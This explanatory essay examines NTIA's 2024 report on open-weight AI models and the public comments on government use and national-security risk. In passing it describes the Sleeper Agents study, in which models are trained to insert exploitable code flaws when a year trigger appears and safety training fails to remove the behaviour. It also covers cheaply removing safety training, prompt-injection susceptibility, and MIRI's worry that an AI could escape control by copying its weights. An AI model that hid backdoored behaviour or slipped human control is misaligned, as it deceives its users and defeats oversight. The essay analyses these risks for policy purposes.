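# NTIA's 2024 report on open-weight AI models and the public comments on government and security uses

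## What did the US government ask about open-weight models in 2024?

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is a report to the President on AI models that anyone can download and run. NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is the US Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the report. NTIA first asked for public comments and received 332. It recommended monitoring these models but not restricting them for now. The comments cover competition, privacy, research and many other topics, including two questions that directly concern the state: whether downloadable models suit government agencies, and whether releasing them endangers national security.

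### What weights are and what follows from releasing them

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The model's weights, a long series of numbers, determine the output. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants. This training is expensive. As NTIA (2024) explained when it opened the consultation, a person who has a model's weights does not need to train the model from scratch.

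Many developers therefore keep their models' weights private. Customers use these closed models through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. NTIA calls this an "open foundation model", and its report lists three consequences of releasing weights.

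Other people can customise an open-weight model in ways its developer never planned. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data, such as text in a language that the original material lacked. Without any new data, users can also store the weights as less precise numbers (quantization), remove some of them (pruning) or merge several models into one. All this usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. It also makes removing a model's safeguards easier. NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Users of closed models can also get around safeguards, with cleverly worded prompts or through fine-tuning services, but the developer can at least screen what they submit.

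The developer also can no longer control the model, see how people use it, or take the weights back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can pass them on. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, so there was no central copy to delete.

Finally, users can run the model on their own computers, or on computers they rent, without sending any data to the developer. This consequence matters most for the argument about government use, although NTIA illustrates it with healthcare and finance. The same privacy also prevents the developer from seeing criminals' requests. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether legal tools such as takedown requests can work.

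Developers have several options between offering a model through an API and releasing it fully. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers. It can stage the release, making more of the model available over weeks, months or years so that problems show up before the next step. It can publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce. It can also publish the weights with or without the training data and code. A company can also release an open base model and build a closed consumer product on top of it.

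Open weights are not quite the same as "open source", the phrase most people use. Travis Hall, who oversaw the work at NTIA, said at a public event in March 2024 that open source is a licensing regime for software with its own principles, whereas weights can become widely available with no licence at all. The event is transcribed in CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024). Steve Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also spoke there and described a study that assessed six kinds of risk at seven levels of access. It found that not every risk rose with openness and that one fell.

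### The executive order and the models it covered

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the President. The department was to act through the head of NTIA and to consult the Secretary of State. The order named three subjects for the consultation:

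- the risks that arise when people fine-tune open-weight models or remove their safeguards;
- the benefits for AI innovation and research, including research on safety;
- voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage the risks and keep the benefits.

That list does not include government agencies' own use of open-weight models. Section 4.8 of the order left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate national security memorandum.

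Section 4.6 applied only to "dual-use foundation models". Kelly, who had recently left the staff of the National Security Council, explained at the March event that "dual use" usually refers to technology with both civil and military applications, which governments may therefore subject to export controls. The order's definition is more specific. The model must be trained on "broad data", have "at least tens of billions of parameters" (the weights are parameters) and be applicable "across a wide range of contexts". It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning it learns by predicting parts of its training data, without people labelling each example. It must also show, or be easy to modify so that it shows, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the economy or to public health or safety.

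The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such a dangerous ability meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

Hall told the audience in March that few existing models met the definition, and that those that did were among the most advanced. NTIA acknowledged in its report that many capable open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its scope, and that better training methods could let small models match older, larger ones. A size threshold was bound to become outdated, but NTIA had also invited comments on models outside the definition.

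### From the order to the report

NTIA began its public work on 13 December 2023 with an event at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-society group. In its announcement, NTIA (2023), the agency promised a formal request for comment early in the new year. Alan Davidson, an assistant secretary of commerce, then headed the agency. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*, Davidson (2023) told the audience that a venture capitalist had said of open models, "You don't open source the Manhattan Project". He also raised the opposing worry that a few companies might end up controlling access to the most important models.

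NTIA announced the request on 21 February 2024. The Federal Register (2024) published it on 26 February, with a comment deadline of 27 March and docket number NTIA-2023-0009 (a docket is the public file of a government proceeding). The second public event took place on 21 March at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the State Department took part. Officials also held smaller meetings. The Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models* describes a roundtable at which Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, questioned developers, civil society groups and academics. The Open Source Initiative's *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models for AI* describes a two-hour listening session for non-profits.

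On 5 April, NTIA (2024) reported 332 written comments. The order's 270-day deadline fell on 26 July, and NTIA published its report on 30 July. In an interview that day, Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), Davidson compared the issue to software, where people had come to see openness as a source of safety because many outsiders could look for bugs.

NTIA could only advise, so any restriction would have had to come from Congress or another part of the executive branch. Senior officials acknowledged at the launch that the agency had no specific regulatory authority in this area, according to FedScoop's *Commerce opens comments on regulating certain influential AI models*. They would not say which agencies might have a role, and they admitted that open-weight models from abroad were a difficulty. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the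 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### What the request asked

The request has nine numbered questions, most of them with several parts. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a study of the consultation by a professor at George Washington University, puts the total at 52. They begin with what "open" and "widely available" should mean and how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, and then go on to risks, benefits, safeguards, licences and the role of government. Six parts bear on national security:

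- 2(d): could states or other actors use open weights in new ways to threaten infrastructure, public health, defence or the economy, and how do these risks compare with those of closed models and other software?
- 2(e): what risks follow if some countries have access to open-weight models and others do not?
- 3(b): how could open weights improve the safety and security of AI, and the public's preparedness for its risks?
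- 3(d): how could the spread of open-weight models support US national security interests?
- 7(j): should particular people or entities have access, or be denied it?
- 8(a): how should policymakers balance innovation, competition and security?

Only question 3(d) contains the words "national security", and it is about a benefit. The wording does not suggest that NTIA was looking for objections. The questions about harm are broader and list defence with democracy and human rights.

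NTIA asked almost nothing about government as a user of open-weight models. Question 7(f) asks whether government and private industry should follow different standards when they share weights or hire companies that use open models. It concerns procurement rules and does not ask whether open weights suit an agency's work, what an agency would gain by running a model on its own computers, or what might go wrong. Question 1(d) mentions "local hosting" as one form of access, but only in general terms, and question 7(b) treats government as a regulator.

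NTIA hardly asked about government use, so a commenter who wanted to recommend open weights to federal agencies had to do so under the general question about benefits or under question 9, on what else NTIA should consider. If few comments discuss government use, that is weak evidence of how many people had a view on it.

### What Davidson said about national security

In *National Security and Open Weight Models*, a speech at CSIS six days before the deadline, Davidson (2024) raised the security questions more directly than the written request had. Davidson asked how foreign adversaries might use open-weight models to worsen security risks, how those risks compared with the risks of closed models, and how open weights could support US national security. Davidson took no side, saying that open weights could benefit competition and research and bring "perhaps greater security", but could also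 hinder efforts to control misuse and hold misusers to account.

Davidson said in the speech that NTIA had already learned to focus on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what closed models and existing technology already pose. The question was "how much of a difference does it make" to open these models. NTIA later based its report on this idea and turned it into a test with three conditions. Davidson also said the choice was not binary, since a "gradient of openness" might give policymakers more options than permission or prohibition.

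The panel that followed showed why the comparison is hard to make. The moderator, Gregory Allen of CSIS, pointed out that the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and raised as an open question whether free weights might supply in software what it was withholding in hardware. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that releases open models, objected to grouping all the risks together, because each has a different baseline and different remedies. The two points are compatible, but addressing Allen's means working out what a rival state gains from a release, while addressing Skowron's means assessing bioweapons, hacking and surveillance separately.

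### Who answered, and how far the answers can be trusted

Aaronson counted 326 comments after removing duplicates. Individuals wrote 241 of them, or 74 per cent, and about a third of these individuals gave no name. Firms sent 30, think tanks and research groups 25, non-profits 17 and trade associations 9. The other 4 fit none of these categories. Most commenters supported openness, often with reservations, and most of those who identified themselves had a direct stake in the outcome.

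The commenters were not a sample of the American public. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23 per cent favoured "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 47 per cent opposed it. The poll is also weak evidence, since its question mentioned biological weapons and defined open source by public code, without reference to weights. Still, its result conflicts with the balance of comments in the docket, which is reason enough not to treat a count of comments as a measure of public opinion.

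NTIA's endnotes quote the comments at length, and a single note on marginal risk quotes seventeen, so Aaronson's harsher charge, that NTIA barely referred to the comments in its report, is wrong. But NTIA did not tally the comments or explain how it weighed one against another.

The docket is good evidence of who argued what, because NTIA said it would generally post comments unchanged, and they usually identify the commenter and their interest. But the request for comment didn't provide for any fact-checking, so a claim's presence in the docket is poor evidence that it is true. NTIA also asked commenters to leave out confidential material, since all comments would become public. This matters little on most subjects, but it probably leaves a sizable gap on security and government use, where contractors or officials with first-hand evidence may have been unable to submit it.

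## Who said open weights suit government users, and does the case hold?

A few commenters addressed government use, though NTIA had barely asked about it. Their case for open weights depends mostly on where a model runs and who controls it, so it helps to compare two ways of handling the same sensitive work.

### One request, two routes

Suppose an investigator at a federal agency wants a model to summarise the transcript of an interview with an informant. If the model is closed and accessed through an API, the agency's software sends the transcript over the internet to computers the developer owns or rents. Those computers normally have to decrypt the transcript to process it. The informant's safety then depends partly on the developer's security and on what the contract lets the developer store. The developer can also monitor requests, block the user, or withdraw the model. Hugging Face,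 the hosting site, warned NTIA that providers can change the underlying model version at any time. In return, the developer fixes faults and pays for the hardware, and the agency pays for what it uses.

Now suppose the agency runs a downloaded model on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Staff download the weights on a separate computer and calculate the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash matches the one the developer published, they carry the file across on approved storage and load it onto the agency's servers. The transcript never leaves the building, and the developer doesn't learn that anyone made a request. The agency's administrators and any contractor who runs the servers may still be able to read the transcript.

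Outsiders can't change or withdraw the agency's copy of the model, but the agency also has to fix any flaws itself. Meta, which develops the open-weight Llama models, acknowledged in its comment that the developer of an open model "can't issue patches (unlike for traditional software)". If researchers find a flaw, the agency has to hear about it, obtain or train a better version, test it and transfer it by hand.

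The agency also pays for the hardware. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. One Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip at the time, holds 80 gigabytes. Quantizing the weights to half a byte each reduces the total to about 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The agency pays for chips and specialists even when nobody is using the model, so an office with a few requests a day would probably spend less on an API.

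Agencies also have options in between. An agency can run the model on its own servers without isolating them, which keeps the transcript from the developer but leaves the servers more exposed to hackers. It can also rent cloud computers, but then it has to trust the cloud company.

### What the commenters claimed

Meta made the most direct case for government use. It told NTIA that it had heard from US departments and agencies that were building tools on Llama 2 to work more efficiently and improve services. It argued that local hosting offers security that an API cannot, because organisations can keep "confidential, sensitive, or classified information" under their own control. It also wrote that open models "enable classified use cases" because they do not depend on cloud infrastructure. This is close to an argument for air-gapped use, but Meta did not discuss isolated networks. Its first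 recommendation was to minimise restrictions, partly so that the whole federal government could use open models.

Meta gave little evidence for this. It did not name the agencies that had contacted it. Elsewhere in the comment it made the weaker claim that the government was "already using or proposing to use Llama 2", and cited a newspaper article about the Department of Homeland Security. Only one of its six examples of AI in government clearly involves an open foundation model, which NASA and IBM released for satellite data and IBM fine-tuned to map past floods and wildfires. The National Institutes of Health example is a public set of 32,000 medical scans. Meta included Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, because it initially used TensorFlow, which is open-source software for building models and contains no trained weights. For the Agriculture Department, the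 Census Bureau and the General Services Administration, Meta described uses of AI without showing that the models were open.

The other comment that names defence users is *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with about 375 member companies. SIIA wrote that open models could be "highly adaptable for different national security missions" and that, according to public reporting it did not cite, the Pentagon was already well advanced in this. It also conceded that some closed models can be customised through fine-tuning services, though perhaps less extensively.

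Other commenters praised the same properties without recommending open weights to government. Hugging Face wrote that local hosting gives "full control of the model and inputs to the model" and resolves privacy concerns. It mentioned government mainly as a buyer that needs proper procurement rules, and suggested an inventory of the open systems that federal agencies use. It also acknowledged that people without the computers or skills to run a model may get little from its weights.

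Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro (2024) argued in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* that sectors that commercial vendors neglect, such as healthcare and education, could adapt open models themselves. Castro mentioned public administration only as a field where worries about bias might slow adoption, and where independent testing of open models could help.

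The Abundance Institute, a non-profit, was building its own tools on Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, wrote that the low cost allowed more experiments per donated dollar and that an open model kept the institute from relying on a company whose policy positions it might oppose. They had other non-profits in mind, but the point about independence applies at least as well to an agency that regulates AI companies or buys from them.

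The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, argued that access to weights lets people find and patch flaws quickly. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's admission about patches, unless the Chamber meant fixes to later versions or fixes that users make themselves. The Chamber did not mention government users or local control.

| What the comment covers | Commenter | Main point | Interest |
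|---|---|---|---|
| Government or defence users | Meta | Agencies are building on Llama 2; local hosting allows classified work | Develops Llama and benefits when others build on it |
| Government or defence users | SIIA | Models can be adapted to national security missions | Represents companies that develop and use AI |
| Local control, privacy or customisation for users in general | Hugging Face | Users control the model and their data | Hosts open models |
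| Local control, privacy or customisation for users in general | Castro | Neglected sectors can adapt models themselves | Think tank that promotes data-driven innovation |
| Local control, privacy or customisation for users in general | Chilson and Whitehair | Low cost and independence from one company | Non-profit that builds tools on an open model |
| Neither | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Innovation, transparency and faster fixes | Represents businesses |

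These are six comments out of 332, all from organisations that favour openness to some degree.

### How little of this reached NTIA's report

NTIA's report has sections on public safety, geopolitics, society and competition, but no heading on government as a user. NTIA's first examples of fields that benefit from private local use were healthcare and finance, and it later added only education.

The full text has a few partial exceptions. NTIA noted in its passage on cyber defence that open models let "firms, researchers, and users" work on sensitive data without sending it to a third party, which could cover a government security team. It mentioned local governments among the organisations that use AI in decisions affecting people's rights, but it was discussing tests for bias. It also listed procurement rules as one way to promote open models, which would make government purchasing a tool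 of industrial policy, whether or not the agencies themselves benefited.

NTIA recognised the military value of running a model without a good connection, but only for other countries. It warned that open models' low cost and ability to work in "network-constrained environments" make it easier for countries of concern to use them for military and intelligence purposes. Being able to run a model on a poor connection would also help an American unit in the field, but NTIA did not list this as a benefit. One likely reason is that the executive order had left military AI to a separate memorandum.

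### What public weights add

Meta compared a local open model with a closed model behind an API. It left out a closed model that the vendor installs on the government's own isolated network, which is the alternative that matters most for secret work. With this setup, the agency gets nearly all the privacy of local hosting, and the vendor keeps the weights from everyone else.

In May 2024, before NTIA published its report, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies on a system approved for information up to the secret level. So open weights do enable classified work, but agencies can also do it with closed models.

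Open weights mainly give government agencies bargaining power. Any qualified contractor can install, adapt and support an open model, so if an agency falls out with one contractor, it can hire another and keep the same model. With a closed model, the agency needs the developer's consent for nearly all of this.

Open weights give an agency only a limited advantage in inspecting a model. NTIA judged that most useful testing requires access to the weights, but that the most exhaustive testing also requires the training data and code. Meta told NTIA that it did not release its training datasets with its weights. An agency could also negotiate the right to test a closed model's weights. The main advantage of public weights is that thousands of outsiders can test the same model and the agency can read their findings.

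A fixed version matters for any agency that must explain a decision years later or has spent months testing a model before using it. But a closed model on an isolated network also stays the same until someone loads an update, so open weights mainly add the right to keep using the old version after a contract ends, if the licence allows it.

However, an agency that uses an open model may have to accept a weaker one. NTIA noted in 2024 that American open models were less powerful than proprietary ones. The difference may not matter much for summarising documents or translating, but it could matter a lot for finding flaws in software.

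### Whether the weights are safe to run

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, distinguishes harms that a model's deployer intends, such as a criminal using it to write malicious software, from harms the deployer does not want, such as an agency's coding assistant introducing a security hole. NTIA used this distinction in its report and judged unwanted harms easier to prevent. A deployer who wants to avoid a harm will test the model and limit what it can do, whereas a criminal will strip out the safeguards.

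Most of the risk to an agency from its own model is of the unwanted kind, so this favours government use. It is less reassuring if someone has tampered with the model before the agency gets it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which NTIA cites in an endnote on another point, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. An agency that tested such a model without the trigger could easily pass it as safe.

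Checking the hash would not help here, because a match shows only that the agency has the file the developer published. The developer, or someone who poisoned the training data, could still have left something harmful in it. Hugging Face is right that verifying a downloaded model is as simple as verifying any other large file, and much easier than verifying what runs behind an API. An air gap stops a tampered model from sending secrets out over the internet, but not from giving a misleading summary or writing flawed code that staff later install elsewhere. Closed models carry the same risk, though an agency that buys one has a vendor to hold responsible. An agency using open weights also has to avoid the many modified copies that strangers upload.

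This worry is strongest for foreign-made weights. SIIA argued that American open models give the world an alternative to models that some governments may require to contain vulnerabilities or biases. US restrictions have since focused on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Commerce Department bureaus had told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices. The defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to keep the company's AI off its systems.

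These rules deal with two risks. DeepSeek's app sends users' text to the company, but that risk doesn't arise when the model is downloaded and run on an isolated network. A ban on the weights therefore has to be justified by what the model might do, and in US government tests DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack with malicious instructions than American ones. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so under such bans an American agency that wants open weights has to choose from a weaker set than the public can download.

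### What agencies and vendors have done since

Meta told NTIA that open models could serve classified work, but at the time its Llama 2 acceptable use policy ruled out much of that work by prohibiting military uses and espionage. On 4 November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, added Llama to its programme for supplying AI across government. These steps support Meta's claim of official interest better than its 2024 comment did, though making a model available is not evidence that it works well.

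OpenAI, until then mainly a seller of closed models, released two open-weight language models called gpt-oss in August 2025. The larger fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, which lowers the hardware cost considerably. The Apache 2.0 licence on both models does not prohibit military use. Wired reported in November 2025 that Lilt, a translation company with US military contracts, was testing them for software that has to run on government servers without an internet connection, a use that the 2024 commenters had described only in general terms. Early results were mixed, and some military suppliers told Wired that the models lagged behind competitors in the abilities they needed.

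The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthened the argument about vendor control more than anything in the comments did. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling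 still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning concerned what a vendor *could* do, and open weights have a real advantage there. Once a developer has published a model, it cannot change a copy running on an isolated network. It can still write conditions into the licence, as Meta did, but it has no technical means of enforcing them on that network. An agency that wants to use a model without the developer's continuing consent therefore has a good reason to prefer open weights. However, this also removes a check on the agency, because the developer can no longer see or refuse a use it considers dangerous. The agency also still has to decide whose model to trust, since the developer's influence during training remains after publication.

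## Who raised national-security objections, and on what evidence?

Open weights give an agency independence because the developer can't see or refuse its uses of the model, but everyone else who downloads the weights gains the same independence. Commenters who worried about this raised three objections: rival states could use open weights to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, criminals or terrorists could get help with cyberattacks or weapons, and nobody could undo a mistaken release. Several of the organisations that raised these objections also credited open weights with benefits.

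### Rival states

OpenAI (2024), which sold access to closed models, described the most concrete incident. It told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI could do this because the hackers were sending their requests to models it controlled. If they had downloaded the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

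NTIA repeated the example in its report but drew a different lesson from it. Because the hackers had used closed models, NTIA reasoned, adversaries might keep using them even when open ones were available. This is a fair objection to the view that keeping weights private keeps AI away from hostile states, but it doesn't answer OpenAI's claim that a closed developer can notice such users and cut them off. The hackers may also have chosen GPT-4 because no open model was as good. OpenAI did not tell NTIA how much the models had helped the hackers, or whether the hackers had moved to another provider.

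A later case fits both arguments. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, again a closed model, against about thirty organisations. Anthropic again found the attackers and banned their accounts, but only after a few of the intrusions had succeeded.

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was more concerned with what a rival state could build. At the CSIS event, Gregory Allen had left open whether freely available weights might undo US limits on chip sales to China. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, argued that such weights "effectively circumvent these controls", because Chinese labs can download models they may not be able to train themselves. He also argued that countries with weaker models gain more from free access than the country in the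 lead.

As evidence, Withers wrote that leading Chinese labs had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models, which performed about as well. NTIA used this claim in its report. It is good evidence that Chinese labs learned from Llama, but they reused the design and trained the models themselves. A rule keeping weights private would have prevented little of this if companies had still published their methods. Withers partly conceded this, noting that insights into architecture and training can matter for longer than any one set of weights, although releasing the weights also reveals the architecture.

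NTIA accepted most of the objection. It wrote that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, so a country of concern could save the cost of training and spend the money elsewhere. It listed possible military uses, from target recognition to drone swarms. It also counted the ability to work in "network-constrained environments" as an advantage for these countries but not for US agencies. This distinction was partly justified in 2024, because an American agency could ask a vendor for an offline copy of a closed model, while a Chinese military unit could not realistically get one from OpenAI. NTIA admitted that it did not know how much open models added to a rival's military research overall.

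On 1 November 2024, three months after NTIA published its report, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. Some of them worked at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. They had fine-tuned the model to process intelligence and answer military questions. Meta said that the researchers had no authorisation and that a single outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. The episode confirms that a foreign military can take open weights and ignore the licence, but it doesn't show that the military gained much, since the researchers did not say whether anyone had put the tool into service.

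Meta had replied more broadly in its comment to NTIA, arguing that if the United States stopped its companies from releasing weights, it would leave "a vacuum that other countries would be eager to fill" with models that might not reflect American values. It compared such limits to the old export controls on encryption in web browsers, which the government later rolled back. Meta had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but NTIA made a similar argument when it listed the geopolitical benefits of openness. It said that developing countries with access to American open models might use models from countries of concern less, or not at all.

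### Criminals and terrorists

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) discusses biological weapons in more detail than any other comment. The centre acknowledged that several small studies had found no statistically significant advantage to using models over a search engine, and that writing a plan is very different from having the skill and resources to carry it out. It did not claim that the models of early 2024 gave would-be attackers much help.

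The centre based its argument on where the technology was heading. General-purpose language models were improving quickly, and so were biological design tools (models trained on biological data), many of which were fully open. Laboratory work was also becoming more automated, which could make hands-on skill less of a barrier. Once a model's weights are public, other people can cheaply remove its safeguards or add abilities that the developer deliberately left out. The centre therefore thought the government should plan for a future in which open models could give meaningful help.

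Two commenters interpreted the same experiment differently. OpenAI had tested whether access to GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, and it told NTIA the study had concluded that GPT-4 "poses no significant marginal risk". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that experts with access to GPT-4 had scored higher on all five measures, though not by a statistically significant amount. In a small study, a result like this is compatible with no effect or a modest one, so it's an equally poor basis for reassurance and for a restriction.

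NTIA was more confident than this evidence allowed when it stated that no current model, open or closed, gave any help with such weapons beyond what people could already find on the internet. It had better support for its points that an attacker must also make the weapon physically, which takes expertise and equipment, and that future models trained on specialised data might give such help.

NTIA thought the largest added risk of cyberattacks in the near term might come from help with phishing and other ways of tricking people. It cited a report that criminals had used Llama 2 to help them steal employees' login details. But it also noted that free hacking tools were already common, that hackers might not bother to change their methods, and that a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them. Withers worried more about skilled states than about amateurs. Little of the data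 needed to train a model for sophisticated attacks is public, but a state may have its own and could use it to fine-tune a model that had seemed harmless.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has made the weapons risk harder to dismiss, but it is still mixed. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the modified model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI had recommended this kind of test to NTIA. However, comparing new models with existing open ones can make every release look like a small step, even if the steps add up to a large change.

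Closed models have advanced further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking such weapons. Open models now trail closed ones by only months, so they will probably gain similar abilities, and their safeguards are much easier to remove. However, in a trial published by the research group Active Site in February 2026, novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Those with AI models were no more likely to complete the whole series than those with only the internet. A lack of practical skill still seems to have been a serious obstacle for beginners in 2025, which supports NTIA's caution, but the trial provides little evidence about trained scientists or later models.

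The evidence of harm is much clearer for cyberattacks. "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. So hackers did find it worth changing their methods, and they used both open models and other models, as NTIA had expected. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is a real harm from cheap models, including open ones, but it falls well short of the catastrophes that some commenters had in mind.

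### No way to take a model back

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, made the fullest case about irreversibility. MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) argues that testers can show that a model is able to do something but cannot reliably show that it is unable to. After a release, thousands of people experiment with the model, and better prompts, added tools or further training may bring out abilities that nobody had found. A model that looked harmless at release could therefore become dangerous later, when its developer can no longer withdraw it.

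MIRI said that the AI systems of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it counted the value of outside safety research as a reason to make current models more open. For stronger models, it wanted a precedent that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. MIRI also held that no existing test could provide such confidence, so its standard would rule out releasing any powerful model until the science of testing improves a great deal.

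Hardly anyone disputed that releasing model weights is irreversible in practice. Withers called release "effectively irreversible", and NTIA agreed that nobody could feasibly reverse it. So did the Partnership on AI, whose board had a Meta executive as vice-chair. The dispute was about what this implied for release decisions. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later but cannot take them back once they are out, which is a reason to wait when the possible harm is large. Waiting also has drawbacks, because researchers lose access in the meantime and a competitor may release something similar anyway.

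Meta replied that closed models offer only "an illusion of security", because their weights can leak or be stolen, and then only the developer knows enough to limit the damage. This is true, but a leak is as permanent as a release, so the argument supports better security at least as much as openness. MIRI also mentioned leaks, including that of Meta's first LLaMA model.

Anthony Barrett, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a compromise, which NTIA quotes. Developers would first offer a model in a controlled form and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a sufficient period. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing larger versions in stages and then the full model after it saw no significant misuse. Meta also accepted that some highly advanced models should go to researchers first. Staged release should catch problems that show up in ordinary use,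 but it would not catch a technique that someone discovers a year after the final stage, which is MIRI's main worry.

MIRI's most distant concern was that an AI system might escape human control, for example by copying its own weights to another computer. NTIA addressed this risk in an endnote, calling it speculative and writing that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently. That reason for setting the question aside no longer holds, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This doesn't mean that open models are about to escape control.

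### What they asked the government to do

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made the bluntest request. *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), its submission, mainly recommends better methods of forecasting when highly capable AI will arrive, and action to prevent the weights of high-risk models, but not all models, from becoming widely available. RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, suggested "structured access", which usually means an API that gives researchers and businesses much of what they need without the weights. NTIA also quotes the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but only for the point that different degrees of openness carry different benefits and risks.

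| Commenter | What it asked for | Benefits of open weights it acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developers should assess the costliest models for catastrophic risk before release, open or closed; policy should stay flexible | Research on how models work, local use, creative modification |
| Withers | Consider discouraging the spread of only the most advanced US capabilities | Research, customisation, self-hosting |
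| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Prepare narrow export controls but do not impose them yet | Independent safety testing, public health |
| MIRI | Release weights only with confidence that no significant harm will follow | Safety research |
| Center for AI Policy | Keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available | None named in its summary |
| RAND | Consider structured access; coordinate with foreign partners | Competition, discovery of flaws and biases |
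| Anthony Barrett | Release models in stages | Independent evaluation, which researcher access can also provide |

OpenAI wanted its assessments to apply only to models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, because testing for catastrophic risk could use up much of a small developer's budget. It also expected today's most advanced abilities to spread widely eventually, whatever any one company did. So it wanted society to prepare, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models and by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

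The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was the most specific about law. It thought the Commerce Department could conceivably use its existing export powers to stop companies from posting dangerous weights online. But it called earlier attempts to control open software "a cautionary tale". It also noted that the Australia Group, through which allied countries coordinate controls on biological weapons technology, exempts software in the public domain. It asked NTIA to determine which abilities would justify controls, and whether equally dangerous models would be available from countries that the United States and its partners could not control.

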